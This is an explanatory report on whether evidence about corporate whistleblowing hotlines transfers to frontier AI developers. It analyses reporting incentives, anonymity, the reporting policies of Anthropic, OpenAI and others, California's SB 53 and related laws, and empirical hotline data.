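# Whether evidence on corporate whistleblowing hotlines applies to frontier AI developers

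## What a company hotline is and how frontier AI developers differ

An internal hotline is a channel through which staff report suspected wrongdoing or danger to their own organization, by name or anonymously. U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, a literature review from a Norwegian anti-corruption center, lists helplines, email addresses, web platforms, letter boxes and meetings with a designated person as possible channels. Many companies pay an outside vendor to run the phone line or web form. Hotlines usually accept reports of corruption, other crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety. A 2019 European Union directive requires every public or private organization with 50 or more staff to have an internal reporting channel.

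Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have similar channels for reporting concerns about model safety. Researchers have studied hotlines for decades, but mostly in other kinds of organizations. Whether their findings apply to AI developers depends on what leads people to report and what the company does with their reports.

### From submission to remedy

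Suppose an engineer at an AI developer believes that the company skipped a test before releasing a model. The test is required by the company's safety framework, which is its published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when they appear. The engineer fills in the hotline vendor's web form without giving a name and receives a case number and password. The engineer can use these to log in later and answer an investigator's questions anonymously.

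The next step is triage. A compliance officer reads the report and decides what kind of matter it is, how urgent it is, and who must stay out of it because the report concerns them. Some of this is simple sorting because, as U4 notes, staff can often report harassment or discrimination through either the hotline or the ordinary complaints system. The engineer's message is a noncompliance report, meaning a report that the developer has broken its own safety framework.

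An investigator then collects documents and interviews people. In this case that means asking the testing team for its logs, which lets the team guess that someone has complained, even if nobody shows them the report. The investigation ends in a finding. The investigator substantiates the allegation if it turns out to be at least partly true, and otherwise may reject it or lack the evidence to decide. Management usually chooses the remedy, which might be to run the test late, withdraw the model, discipline someone or rewrite the procedure. A careful company also tells the reporter how the matter ended.

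The case is different if the company did run the test, but the engineer thinks it cannot detect the danger it is meant to detect. The same steps follow, but the investigator has no rule to check the facts against. Competent colleagues with the same information may disagree with the engineer, and an investigator with a background in fraud or employment law has no good way to tell who is right. The engineer has raised a disputed technical judgment, meaning a safety question on which competent, informed people disagree and which no rule settles.

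### The decision to report

A simple model helps to keep the causes apart. A person who has noticed a problem reports it if

p × B > r × C

where p is the chance that the report changes something, B is the good that the change would do, r is the chance of retaliation and C is its cost. Retaliation here means any harm to a person because they reported, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. B and C are values in the reporter's own reckoning, so B is large for someone who cares a great deal about the people at risk.

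Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a change at 30% and its value at 100, and the chance of retaliation at 10% and its harm at 200. The left side is 30 and the right side is 20, so the engineer reports. If the engineer then realizes that colleagues would probably guess the source and doubles r to 20%, the right side becomes 40 and the engineer keeps quiet, even though the danger from the model hasn't changed.

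Most of the common failures that U4 collects from the literature fit this scheme. Poor handling of cases lowers p, while retaliation and breaches of confidentiality raise r. When channels are few or hard to reach, reporting also takes more effort, which the formula leaves out.

Motivation is harder to fit into the formula. Some of the research that U4 reviews attributes whistleblowing to moral ideals and emotional commitments rather than self-interest. In a study of South Korea's central government, the strongest predictors of internal whistleblowing were a positive attitude toward it and support from colleagues and the organization. The formula can account for part of this, since B may include the value of doing the right thing and C may include the contempt of colleagues. But a person who acts from duty may report even when p is close to zero, which no sensible values of the four terms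 would predict. So the formula is more useful for identifying which cause a finding bears on than for describing how people think.

Two conditions stand outside it. Someone has to notice the problem in the first place, and the handler has to be able to judge the report when it arrives. Roughly, then:

chance of a fix = chance that someone notices × chance that they report × chance that the handler judges rightly and the company acts

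The inequality applies only to the middle factor. A company could halve the fear of retaliation and still gain little if its handlers close every case they cannot understand. The last two factors also affect each other over time, because p is in effect the reporter's guess about the last one, and staff will lower that guess if they see sound reports lead to no action.

People can also raise concerns outside the hotline. Their manager probably understands the technical point but may have made the decision in question. Open discussion, in a meeting or on an internal message board, lets other experts check the claim, but the person raising it gives up anonymity. A regulator may be able to demand documents, though existing law does not fit every AI risk. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that rules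 protecting reports of lawbreaking, or even of threats to public health, might not clearly cover a risk such as AI persuasion.

Employees can also go to the press, usually as a last resort. In the *Transformer* article, a journalist with long experience of whistleblowers reports that almost all of them first raised the concern informally, generally more than once, and then tried an official channel. Resigning ends the risk of retaliation at work but also the person's access to information. If the person stays silent, p and r are both zero.

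People weigh these options against one another, so it is hard to interpret a hotline that receives few reports. Staff may be afraid to use it, or they may be raising concerns directly with managers who listen. U4 describes research in which staff at first preferred to raise integrity questions through a web interface and moved to face-to-face conversations as trust grew. In a company like that, hotline reports could fall because trust had grown.

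### Five differences

Frontier AI developers differ from the companies in most hotline research in five ways, and each affects a particular part of the model.

- Many safety concerns at these companies are disputed technical judgments. This lowers p, because a handler may be unable to tell a sound report from a mistaken one.
- Often only a few people could have made a given report. This raises r, even where the form asks for no name.
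- Staff hold large amounts of company stock and options. Dismissal can cost them the unvested equity, the part that an employee loses on leaving before a set date, and this raises C.
- Many staff believe in the company's mission and feel loyal to the colleagues who share it. This can raise B, because they care about the outcome, and also C, because they could lose their standing in work that they think matters.
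- Developers keep much of their work secret from rivals and sometimes from their own staff. Fewer people are in a position to notice a problem, and a reporter who sees only part of it has a weaker case, which lowers p.

Employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have held unusually large amounts of equity. The company first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees then held about 1.8 billion stock options and over 1.1 billion other equity awards, worth close to $250 billion at the offer price. It also cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees had holdings of more than $10 million.

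These totals do not separate vested from unvested stock, and a dismissed employee can lose only the unvested part. Vested shares can still be subject to limits on selling. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), but a sales restriction does not by itself take vested shares away from someone who leaves. OpenAI's stock is still private. Its finance chief told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Most OpenAI employees work at will, meaning that the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and Transformer notes that they could lose future payouts if it does.

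Owning stock also creates a cost that r × C leaves out. If a successful report delays a product, the share price may fall, and the reporter then loses money even if no one retaliates.

U4 names loyalty to the organization, together with a negative view of whistleblowing among staff, as the most cited barrier to an effective internal system. AI developers also give employees a public purpose to be loyal to. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its share sale, states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A purpose written in a charter is weak evidence of what employees believe, but an employee who accepts it could see a safety report as serving that purpose or as damaging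 the company they most trust to pursue it.

Secrecy may be loosening somewhat. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols provide for a secure on-site environment and discussions with employees. If employees speak frankly in those discussions, a concern could reach outsiders with the technical knowledge to judge it, which most hotline handlers lack.

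### Small companies and small groups

Anthropic and OpenAI are no longer small companies. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) listed 300 employees at Anthropic, up from 85 at the start of the same year, and 770 at OpenAI, up from 375 that February. Those figures appear to date from 2023. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees by the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Tetley (2026) cited a March *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. The 8,000 figure is a target from unnamed sources.

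So the premise no longer holds for these two companies, and it never held for Google DeepMind or Meta's AI division, which belong to far larger corporations. Even when Anthropic had 85 people, it was above the size at which the EU requires a reporting channel. For ordinary misconduct such as expense fraud or harassment, a developer with 5,000 employees resembles many other fairly large companies, so hotline research should be directly relevant to it.

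Growth has also changed who works at these companies. At least four in five of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. Early believers with very large financial stakes may now be a minority of the people at AI developers who could use the hotline.

For a safety concern, though, anonymity depends on the size of the anonymity set, the group of people who could plausibly have made a given anonymous report, rather than on total headcount. If a manager knows only that the reporter is one of n people, a guess at the reporter's name has a 1/n chance of being right. That chance is about 0.02% for 5,300 people and 17% for the six people who saw a particular test result.

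Real managers have other clues. They may know, for example, that one of the six argued against the release in a meeting, that two were on leave that week, and that the report's wording resembles somebody's emails. Such clues may quickly narrow the six to two. A manager can also do harm without guessing right, by leaving all six off the next project.

A larger company can have a smaller anonymity set. A company of 300 might discuss a worrying result at a meeting that everyone attends, while a company of 5,300 with stricter security might confine the same result to one team. Public headcounts don't show how many people know a typical safety-relevant fact. It is reasonable to infer that the group is often small, given how technical teams work and how much developers have to protect, but this is not a measurement.

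### When a finding transfers

A research finding transfers to a new setting if it also holds there. That depends on whether the causes behind the finding are present there, and a general resemblance between the organizations studied and the new one is a poor guide to this.

Suppose a bank with 40,000 employees introduces an anonymous web form and gets more reports about sales practices. If the form worked because each teller could hide among thousands of others, the same form should help an AI developer's staff report something that thousands of them can see. It should help much less with reporting a test result that only six people saw. Whether the bank's evidence applies therefore has to be judged separately for each kind of report, even within one company.

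Whether the evidence applies also depends on which outcome researchers measured. U4 cites a study by Stubben and Welch (2020) in which companies with more internal reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits. One possible cause is that managers heard about lawbreaking early and stopped it. The same could happen at an AI developer with billing fraud or discrimination. But a poor judgment about whether a model is safe may break no law, so there may be no fine or lawsuit to avoid even if the model is dangerous.

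Sometimes only the direction of an effect will apply to AI developers. If employees with more unvested pay reported less in ordinary companies, it would be fair to guess that the same is true at AI developers, but not that the effect is the same size. Holdings at Anthropic are probably far outside the range in such a study, and belief in the mission could make employees more likely to report.

Noncompliance reports can be checked against a written rule, as fraud reports can, so the evidence on how companies investigate ordinary allegations applies to them to some extent. But the people who know that a developer skipped a test may be as few as those who doubt that the test works, so the evidence on anonymity from large workforces is much less reassuring for them.

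## What AI developers' policies and the law provide

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy on how staff can report safety concerns. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed only parts of theirs, mostly in answers to a survey. These documents are evidence of how a company designed its reporting channel, but weak evidence of how its managers treat people who use it. The design still matters because the companies promise more to an engineer who reports a broken rule than to one who thinks a decision within the rules was unsafe.

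### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It last revised the reporting policy in February 2026. Staff can report by email or through an anonymous hotline run by an outside vendor. Reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP, and the board receives quarterly updates. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president instead, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies.

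The officer knows the RSP and the science behind it, and so can judge much better than a fraud investigator whether a test was adequate. But the officer also helps make the decisions that someone reporting noncompliance is likely to question. The exception for reports about the officer may not help much, because an engineer who finds that a test is missing may not know who agreed to skip it.

Under the policy, an informal conversation about a possible breach does not count as a report. This is practical, because researchers argue about tests constantly and nobody could log every argument. But almost all whistleblowers begin informally, according to the journalist Transformer interviewed. An Anthropic engineer could press a manager for weeks without starting the formal process, and the board might never hear about it.

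Under the policy, reporters are also asked to leave out sensitive technical details, which would otherwise pass through email or a vendor's servers. The omission matters little if the allegation is that a required test never took place, because an investigator can check the logs. It matters more if the reporter thinks the test doesn't work, because the allegation then depends on those details. An anonymous reporter would have to supply them later, and each added detail could narrow the group of people who might have written the report.

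This policy covers only breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that it has not published. In a late-2025 survey, it told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies' safety practices, that its internal policy covered credible safety concerns even when no specific rule had been broken. An engineer whose concern rests on a disputed technical judgment may therefore be able to report it under that policy, but outsiders cannot read the terms.

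What counts as noncompliance also depends on the RSP, which Anthropic keeps changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, after the latest known revision of the reporting policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published the same month, criticized Anthropic for retreating from its earlier commitments to pause development and urged it to replace qualitative risk thresholds with numbers. Once a developer drops a commitment, staff can no longer report a breach of it. And if a written threshold is vague, whether a model has crossed it becomes a disputed technical judgment.

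### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) dates from January 12, and the Future of Life Institute was still using that version in July. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) treated AI safety as a matter of violations of law, regulation or company policy. The 2026 version adds a category called AI Safety Concerns, which covers any good-faith concern that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in the launch process and insufficient safeguards against known risks. The policy therefore clearly covers disputed technical judgments, but OpenAI handles them differently from misconduct.

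When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before choosing an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, the company may check on that person again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

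When someone reports a safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team consults subject-matter experts and checks whether "the right decision makers" are acting on sufficient information. The team may conclude that they are, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline for the review and promises only that the compliance team will follow up and tell the reporter when the review has ended.

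A good argument for this design is that a compliance officer cannot decide whether a test would detect a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, but can find out whether the people who approved the release had seen the engineer's evidence. If they hadn't, getting it to them may solve the problem. But if they had seen it and rejected it, the review can end without anyone outside the original decision having judged the merits. The policy also doesn't require a check for conflicts of interest among the experts who advise on a safety concern, even though the person who knows most about a test may well have designed it.

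It is unclear which procedure applies to a skipped test. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, among the safety concerns, which suggests the informal review. But it treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so the classification could depend on whether someone skipped the test on purpose. The engineer may not know this, and a formal investigation is supposed to establish such facts. Violations of law are also misconduct, whether intentional or not, and California law now requires the largest developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI could therefore reasonably send every credible noncompliance report to an investigator, but the policy does not commit it to doing so.

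OpenAI defines retaliation broadly enough to include isolating someone or singling them out, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who wanted to punish a reporter could disguise the punishment as either. OpenAI states that it cannot identify a reporter from the metadata of its Integrity Line, the hotline that its compliance team manages, but colleagues can still guess who made a report from its content. OpenAI also promises, but only in the policy's EU appendix, not to pass on information from which someone could indirectly deduce the reporter's identity, unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. This is probably the most useful protection for someone who is, say, one of six people who saw a result.

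AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer and found that it at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy lacks an appeals process and does not tell staff whether they could enforce its promises in court. AIWI notes that American companies generally write employment contracts that give them full discretion over dismissal, so an internal policy may not create any legal right.

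AIWI therefore advises staff to see a lawyer before escalating a serious concern. It cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This is weaker evidence that internal reporting is dangerous than it appears, because internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally added little risk. AIWI also reports that 75% of successful whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had gone to their employer first. In addition, a company cannot punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator if it does not know about the report.

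### What the other developers have disclosed

Google DeepMind has no public reporting policy of its own. Google's code of conduct lists channels for raising concerns and prohibits retaliation. In the late-2025 survey, the company told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing function has its own AI experts, can investigate senior managers without approval and can pay for outside expertise. It also claimed to acknowledge reports within seven days, give updates within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. As described, these arrangements deal with the problem of the unqualified handler better than anything OpenAI has published, but the description consists of boxes the company ticked on the survey form.

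Meta has not published its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, though covered staff can read it. In 2026, Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a separate procedure for AI risks that would allow anonymous reports. Staff could use it to report noncompliance with Meta's safety framework, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The reports would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. As at Anthropic, technically qualified people would handle reports about matters close to their own work.

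xAI has disclosed the least of these three. In the late-2025 survey it described a policy that covers violations of law but not breaches of its own safety framework, allows anonymous reports without specifying any technical protection, and sets no deadlines. An xAI engineer with a disputed technical judgment would fall outside that policy altogether.

### Scoring the policies

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index scores nine companies' reporting systems from 0 to 10 on 29 items. The items come from international standards and the EU directive, with some additions specific to AI. The institute drew on public documents and survey answers and gave a zero wherever it had no information.

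| Company | Average | Channels and coverage | Protection from retaliation | Investigation | Governance of the system | AI-specific terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
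| Mistral | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top four companies score far higher than the rest, but the gap partly reflects how much each company discloses. Z.ai, for example, skipped the whistleblowing part of the survey and has published no policy, so its score of zero is little evidence of what happens inside the company.

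The order of the top three means almost nothing. OpenAI received a zero for anonymous two-way communication between reporter and investigator, although its policy describes it. The averages appear to weight the five groups of items equally. If so, changing this one score to a 10 would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind.

Some high scores are also misleading about safety concerns. OpenAI earned full marks for acknowledging reports quickly and giving feedback within three months, but its policy promises this only for reports of misconduct. Google DeepMind scored 0 for prompt acknowledgment despite its earlier survey answer. It may have answered differently in 2026, or the institute may have wanted a document.

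Every company scored zero on effectiveness metrics. A good score would require tracking such things as the outcomes of reports, how long investigations take, the share of anonymous reports, retaliation and reporters' satisfaction. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Anthropic has promised to monitor and review its system, and has informally released some information about its use. The zero scores therefore do not prove that the developers track nothing, but outsiders have no regular figures to examine.

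Without such figures, nobody can check whether a better policy leads to better results. A score for a policy's text does not measure how likely a report is to change something or to bring retaliation, which a potential reporter has to estimate. Staff may not know that the policy exists, or may have watched a manager ignore it. The institute itself concluded that Meta undermined its reasonable policy scores by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a person promises not to criticize the company.

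### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025). The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both conditions. More companies probably qualify now.

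California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. If the developer fails to comply, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that skips a test its framework requires has therefore probably broken the law, which might not have been true before SB 53. An employee who reports the skipped test can now be protected by California's general whistleblower statute, which covers reports of legal violations made to the government or to someone in the company with authority over the employee or the power to correct the violation. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation occurred.

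SB 53 protects reports of danger that don't involve a violation only when they come from a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include losing control of a model, when this injures someone, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), when this leads to harm. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to the public stemming from what the law calls a catastrophic risk.

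Under the strict definition of catastrophic risk, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

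An engineer might think that a company's test for biological weapons knowledge doesn't work. If the engineer is right, neither the engineer nor the company knows whether the model is dangerous. That is a serious concern, but it is hard to describe as a specific danger without a working test. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the engineer could instead argue that the company broke the law if it announced that its tests had ruled out the danger. But the law makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and this probably protects a company whose other experts honestly disagreed with the engineer.

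Large frontier developers must also provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. A reporter needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. In January 2026, AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to the monthly updates or the quarterly sharing, though the company may do both in practice.

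The monthly update required by SB 53 could matter a good deal for reports about disputed technical judgments. A company can formally close such a report quickly, but it has to tell the reporter what it did. The law does not require the company to give technical reasons or to let anyone else reconsider its answer.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees need only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry, and whose identity becomes known, may therefore have no claim under SB 53. An employee who does qualify need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, so most of the deterrence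 has to come from lawsuits.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual, anonymized summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These summaries may become the first regular public data on whistleblowing at AI developers, but they will not include reports made only within a company.

### Does SB 53 cover too few people?

The Institute for Law & AI argues that it is unclear which employees are covered. A broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, because they help manage the risk of stolen weights, while a narrow reading would cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide, and employees who are unsure whether they are protected may stay quiet. Contractors have no protection under either reading, although developers often hire them to evaluate models or attack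 the models to find flaws.

The institute also warns that companies can probably work out who made an anonymous report, and that restricting the channel to covered employees makes this easier by narrowing the pool of suspects. How much easier depends on the report. If 200 people in a company of 5,300 are covered, the restriction makes a random guess about 26 times as likely to be right. But if only six people saw the test result being reported, and all six are covered safety staff, the restriction makes no difference. AIWI notes that OpenAI does not appear to limit who can use its channel.

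One argument for the narrow scope, set out by the institute, is that people responsible for critical safety incidents are probably the best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed. Every employee can still report a violation of the law. The institute's earlier article, *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, gives another reason for limits. A law that protected every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff, and might protect someone who published dangerous information.

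Politics also mattered, because a bill that protected everyone might not have passed. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill, in 2024. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 as much narrower and taking "a very light-touch approach".

The critics have the stronger case on protection from retaliation. The argument about secrets seems a weak defense of this limit. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, so covering more employees would not let anyone publish secrets or take them to a competitor. The argument about informed reports is better, since poor reports take up scarce experts' time. But it is mainly a reason to screen reports carefully, and a poor reason to let a company fire an infrastructure engineer who came across an alarming result and told the Attorney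 General.

### Other laws

Illinois has copied much of the California law. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same definition of a covered employee, the same danger standard, and the same anonymous channel with monthly updates as California's law. The duty to follow a published framework and a new requirement for a yearly independent audit begin only in 2028. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, which could include how it handles noncompliance reports, though the audit provision doesn't mention those reports.

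The limit on who is covered may matter less in Illinois. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the state's general whistleblower statute already protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 315 leaves that statute in place.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed in late 2025 and has since been amended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as built on the same template as the California and Illinois laws. New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It protects contractors and covers dangers that break no law, and according to the Institute for Law & AI, the danger need only threaten one person. This helps few people who work for frontier developers, because most of these companies have their headquarters in California.

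A proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply across the country, but Congress had not passed it when AIWI wrote in January 2026. The Daily Herald reported that when Pritzker signed the Illinois bill in July, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation.

The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also applies to developers whose shares are listed on a US stock market. It requires a listed company's audit committee to set up a confidential, anonymous way for employees to raise concerns about accounting and auditing. It also protects employees who report suspected securities fraud, even if they report it only to a supervisor. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are listed and so subject to these rules. The public share sale that Cameron reported brings Anthropic under them too, and they will apply to OpenAI if it lists.

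These duties concern investors, so a dangerous model is not in itself a Sarbanes-Oxley matter, but it could become one if the company misled shareholders about it. If a listed developer skipped a required test but told investors it followed its safety framework, an engineer who knew both facts might have a protected securities complaint as well as a safety concern. An engineer who merely thought the test was poor would find it much harder to argue that their complaint was protected.

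## Records of hotline use in large companies

Hotline reports normally stay inside the company that receives them, so for years outsiders could hardly tell whether staff used hotlines. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to have one for accounting concerns, but a company can comply by setting up a phone number it never promotes. Even so, Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* (2019) counted 244 companies that had admitted since 2008 that their whistleblower policy or hotline was missing or inadequate.

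*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) gave the first academic account of hotline reports. It analyzed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, the largest vendor of hotline systems. Anthropic uses the same vendor for its anonymous line, according to AIWI.

### What staff report

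NAVEX let the researchers see the type of allegation in each report, how much information the reporter gave, how often managers opened the report, how long the review took and how it ended. It did not let them read what reporters had written or see anyone's identity. Of the reporters who stated their connection to the company, 92% were employees.

More than half of the reports (54.9%) concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Business integrity (including bribery and falsified records) accounted for 15.7%, misuse of company assets for 11.8% and workplace safety for 8.1%. Accounting and financial concerns, the only kind for which the law required a hotline, made up 0.7%. A channel's purpose is therefore a poor guide to what staff will report through it. An AI developer that opens a hotline for catastrophic risks should probably expect many complaints about managers.

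The mix of reports also changed with events outside the companies. The share of accounting reports fell after 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act introduced rewards for people who reported such matters to the government. The share of personnel reports peaked in 2017, at the height of the #MeToo movement. In *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, Welch and Stubben (2020) suggest that people may have become more willing to talk about harassment that year, and that harassment itself may not have increased. Any count of reports is ambiguous in this way, because it depends on both how many problems people notice and how readily they report them.

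### Fewer lawsuits and fines

Companies with more reports might have more legal trouble because they had more misconduct, or less because managers heard about it early. Stubben and Welch also considered that employees who expect to lose their jobs might file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection, and that a written report might later help someone sue the company.

The study measured how actively each company used its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in them, and how often managers reviewed them. It then compared these measures with later lawsuits and government fines, using regressions to control for other measured company traits. Companies with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and fines, and paid less in both.

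In 2018, the two researchers quantified the link between use of the system and lawsuits in an earlier version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, compares companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. If use followed a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above the average would be more active than about 84% of the others.

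| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

So if a group of average companies faced 100 lawsuits over three years, a similar group of much more active companies would face about 93, a modest difference. The difference in money is larger, which implies that the active companies paid about 15% less per lawsuit. They may have avoided the most expensive cases, or settled for less because they already knew the facts. The three-year figures are probably the better guide, since people often sue long after the events.

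Stubben and Welch conclude that a high count of hotline reports is usually a good sign. In their view, all companies have problems, and the count mostly reflects how well news of those problems reaches managers. They warn executives against trying to lower the count, as some have done by changing the hotline's number or ignoring reports.

They also found that secondhand reports did more than firsthand ones to help companies avoid lawsuits and fines. This is because the two kinds of report tend to be about different things, not because hearsay is more accurate. A firsthand report is more likely to be a minor complaint about the reporter's own situation, such as a broken thermostat, while a secondhand one is more likely to accuse a colleague of something serious. The finding probably does not apply to safety concerns at an AI developer. An engineer who personally ran a dangerous-capability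 test and distrusts the result has a serious concern to report, and knows more about it than someone who only heard about the test.

Reports with few details were also unusually useful. Compliance officers told Welch and Stubben that some reporters write very little at first because they want to see who responds, then explain everything once they find someone they trust. This finding is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's request that reporters leave out sensitive technical details. But it depends on a follow-up conversation, which is easier when reporters give their names, as 71.5% did in the study.

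### Whether the reports cause the difference

The study compares companies that use their hotlines a lot with companies that use them little, and those companies differ in other ways too. Every company in the study already had a hotline, so the results are not direct evidence of what happens when a company installs one.

Suppose there are 200 companies and hotlines have no effect on lawsuits. Half the companies are well run. Their staff trust management and file three reports per 100 employees, and their managers behave decently, so each company faces five lawsuits. The other half are badly run, and each receives one report per 100 employees and faces ten lawsuits. A researcher who looked only at reports and lawsuits would find that companies with three times as many reports per employee had half as many lawsuits. But a badly run company that pushed its staff to file more reports would still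 face ten lawsuits.

The study's findings make this plausible. Companies that used their reporting systems more were older and more profitable. Among the large companies for which the researchers had a measure of corporate governance, those with weak governance used their systems less. Companies whose accounts showed signs of manipulated earnings also used them less. Regressions can adjust for profits, age and other measurable traits, but they can't easily adjust for whether managers are honest or pleasant to work for.

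Companies with more hotline reports have fewer lawsuits. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Stubben and Welch argue that the opposite would be true if serious misconduct were driving both. More misconduct should also send more people to regulators, but they found no evidence that companies with active hotlines had more external reports. They interpret both results as support for the view that hotlines bring managers information they can act on.

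This is a good answer to the claim that many reports mean a company is in trouble. It does not rule out that good management produces both the reports and the clean legal record, because good management would also lead to fewer lawsuits and no extra reports to regulators. Welch and Stubben come close to conceding this when they write that the number of reports seems to reflect "a positive feedback culture". If that culture keeps the legal record clean, a high number of reports is a result of the culture and not the cause of the clean record.

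The figures could also understate any benefit from the hotline, because companies with more misconduct presumably get somewhat more reports. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured effect, or zero. An experiment in which a company promoted its hotline in randomly chosen offices would provide much better evidence.

A director can use the number of reports as a sign of whether staff trust the company, without knowing the cause. But an AI developer deciding whether to spend money on promoting its hotline needs to know whether more reports would themselves prevent harm, which the study cannot establish.

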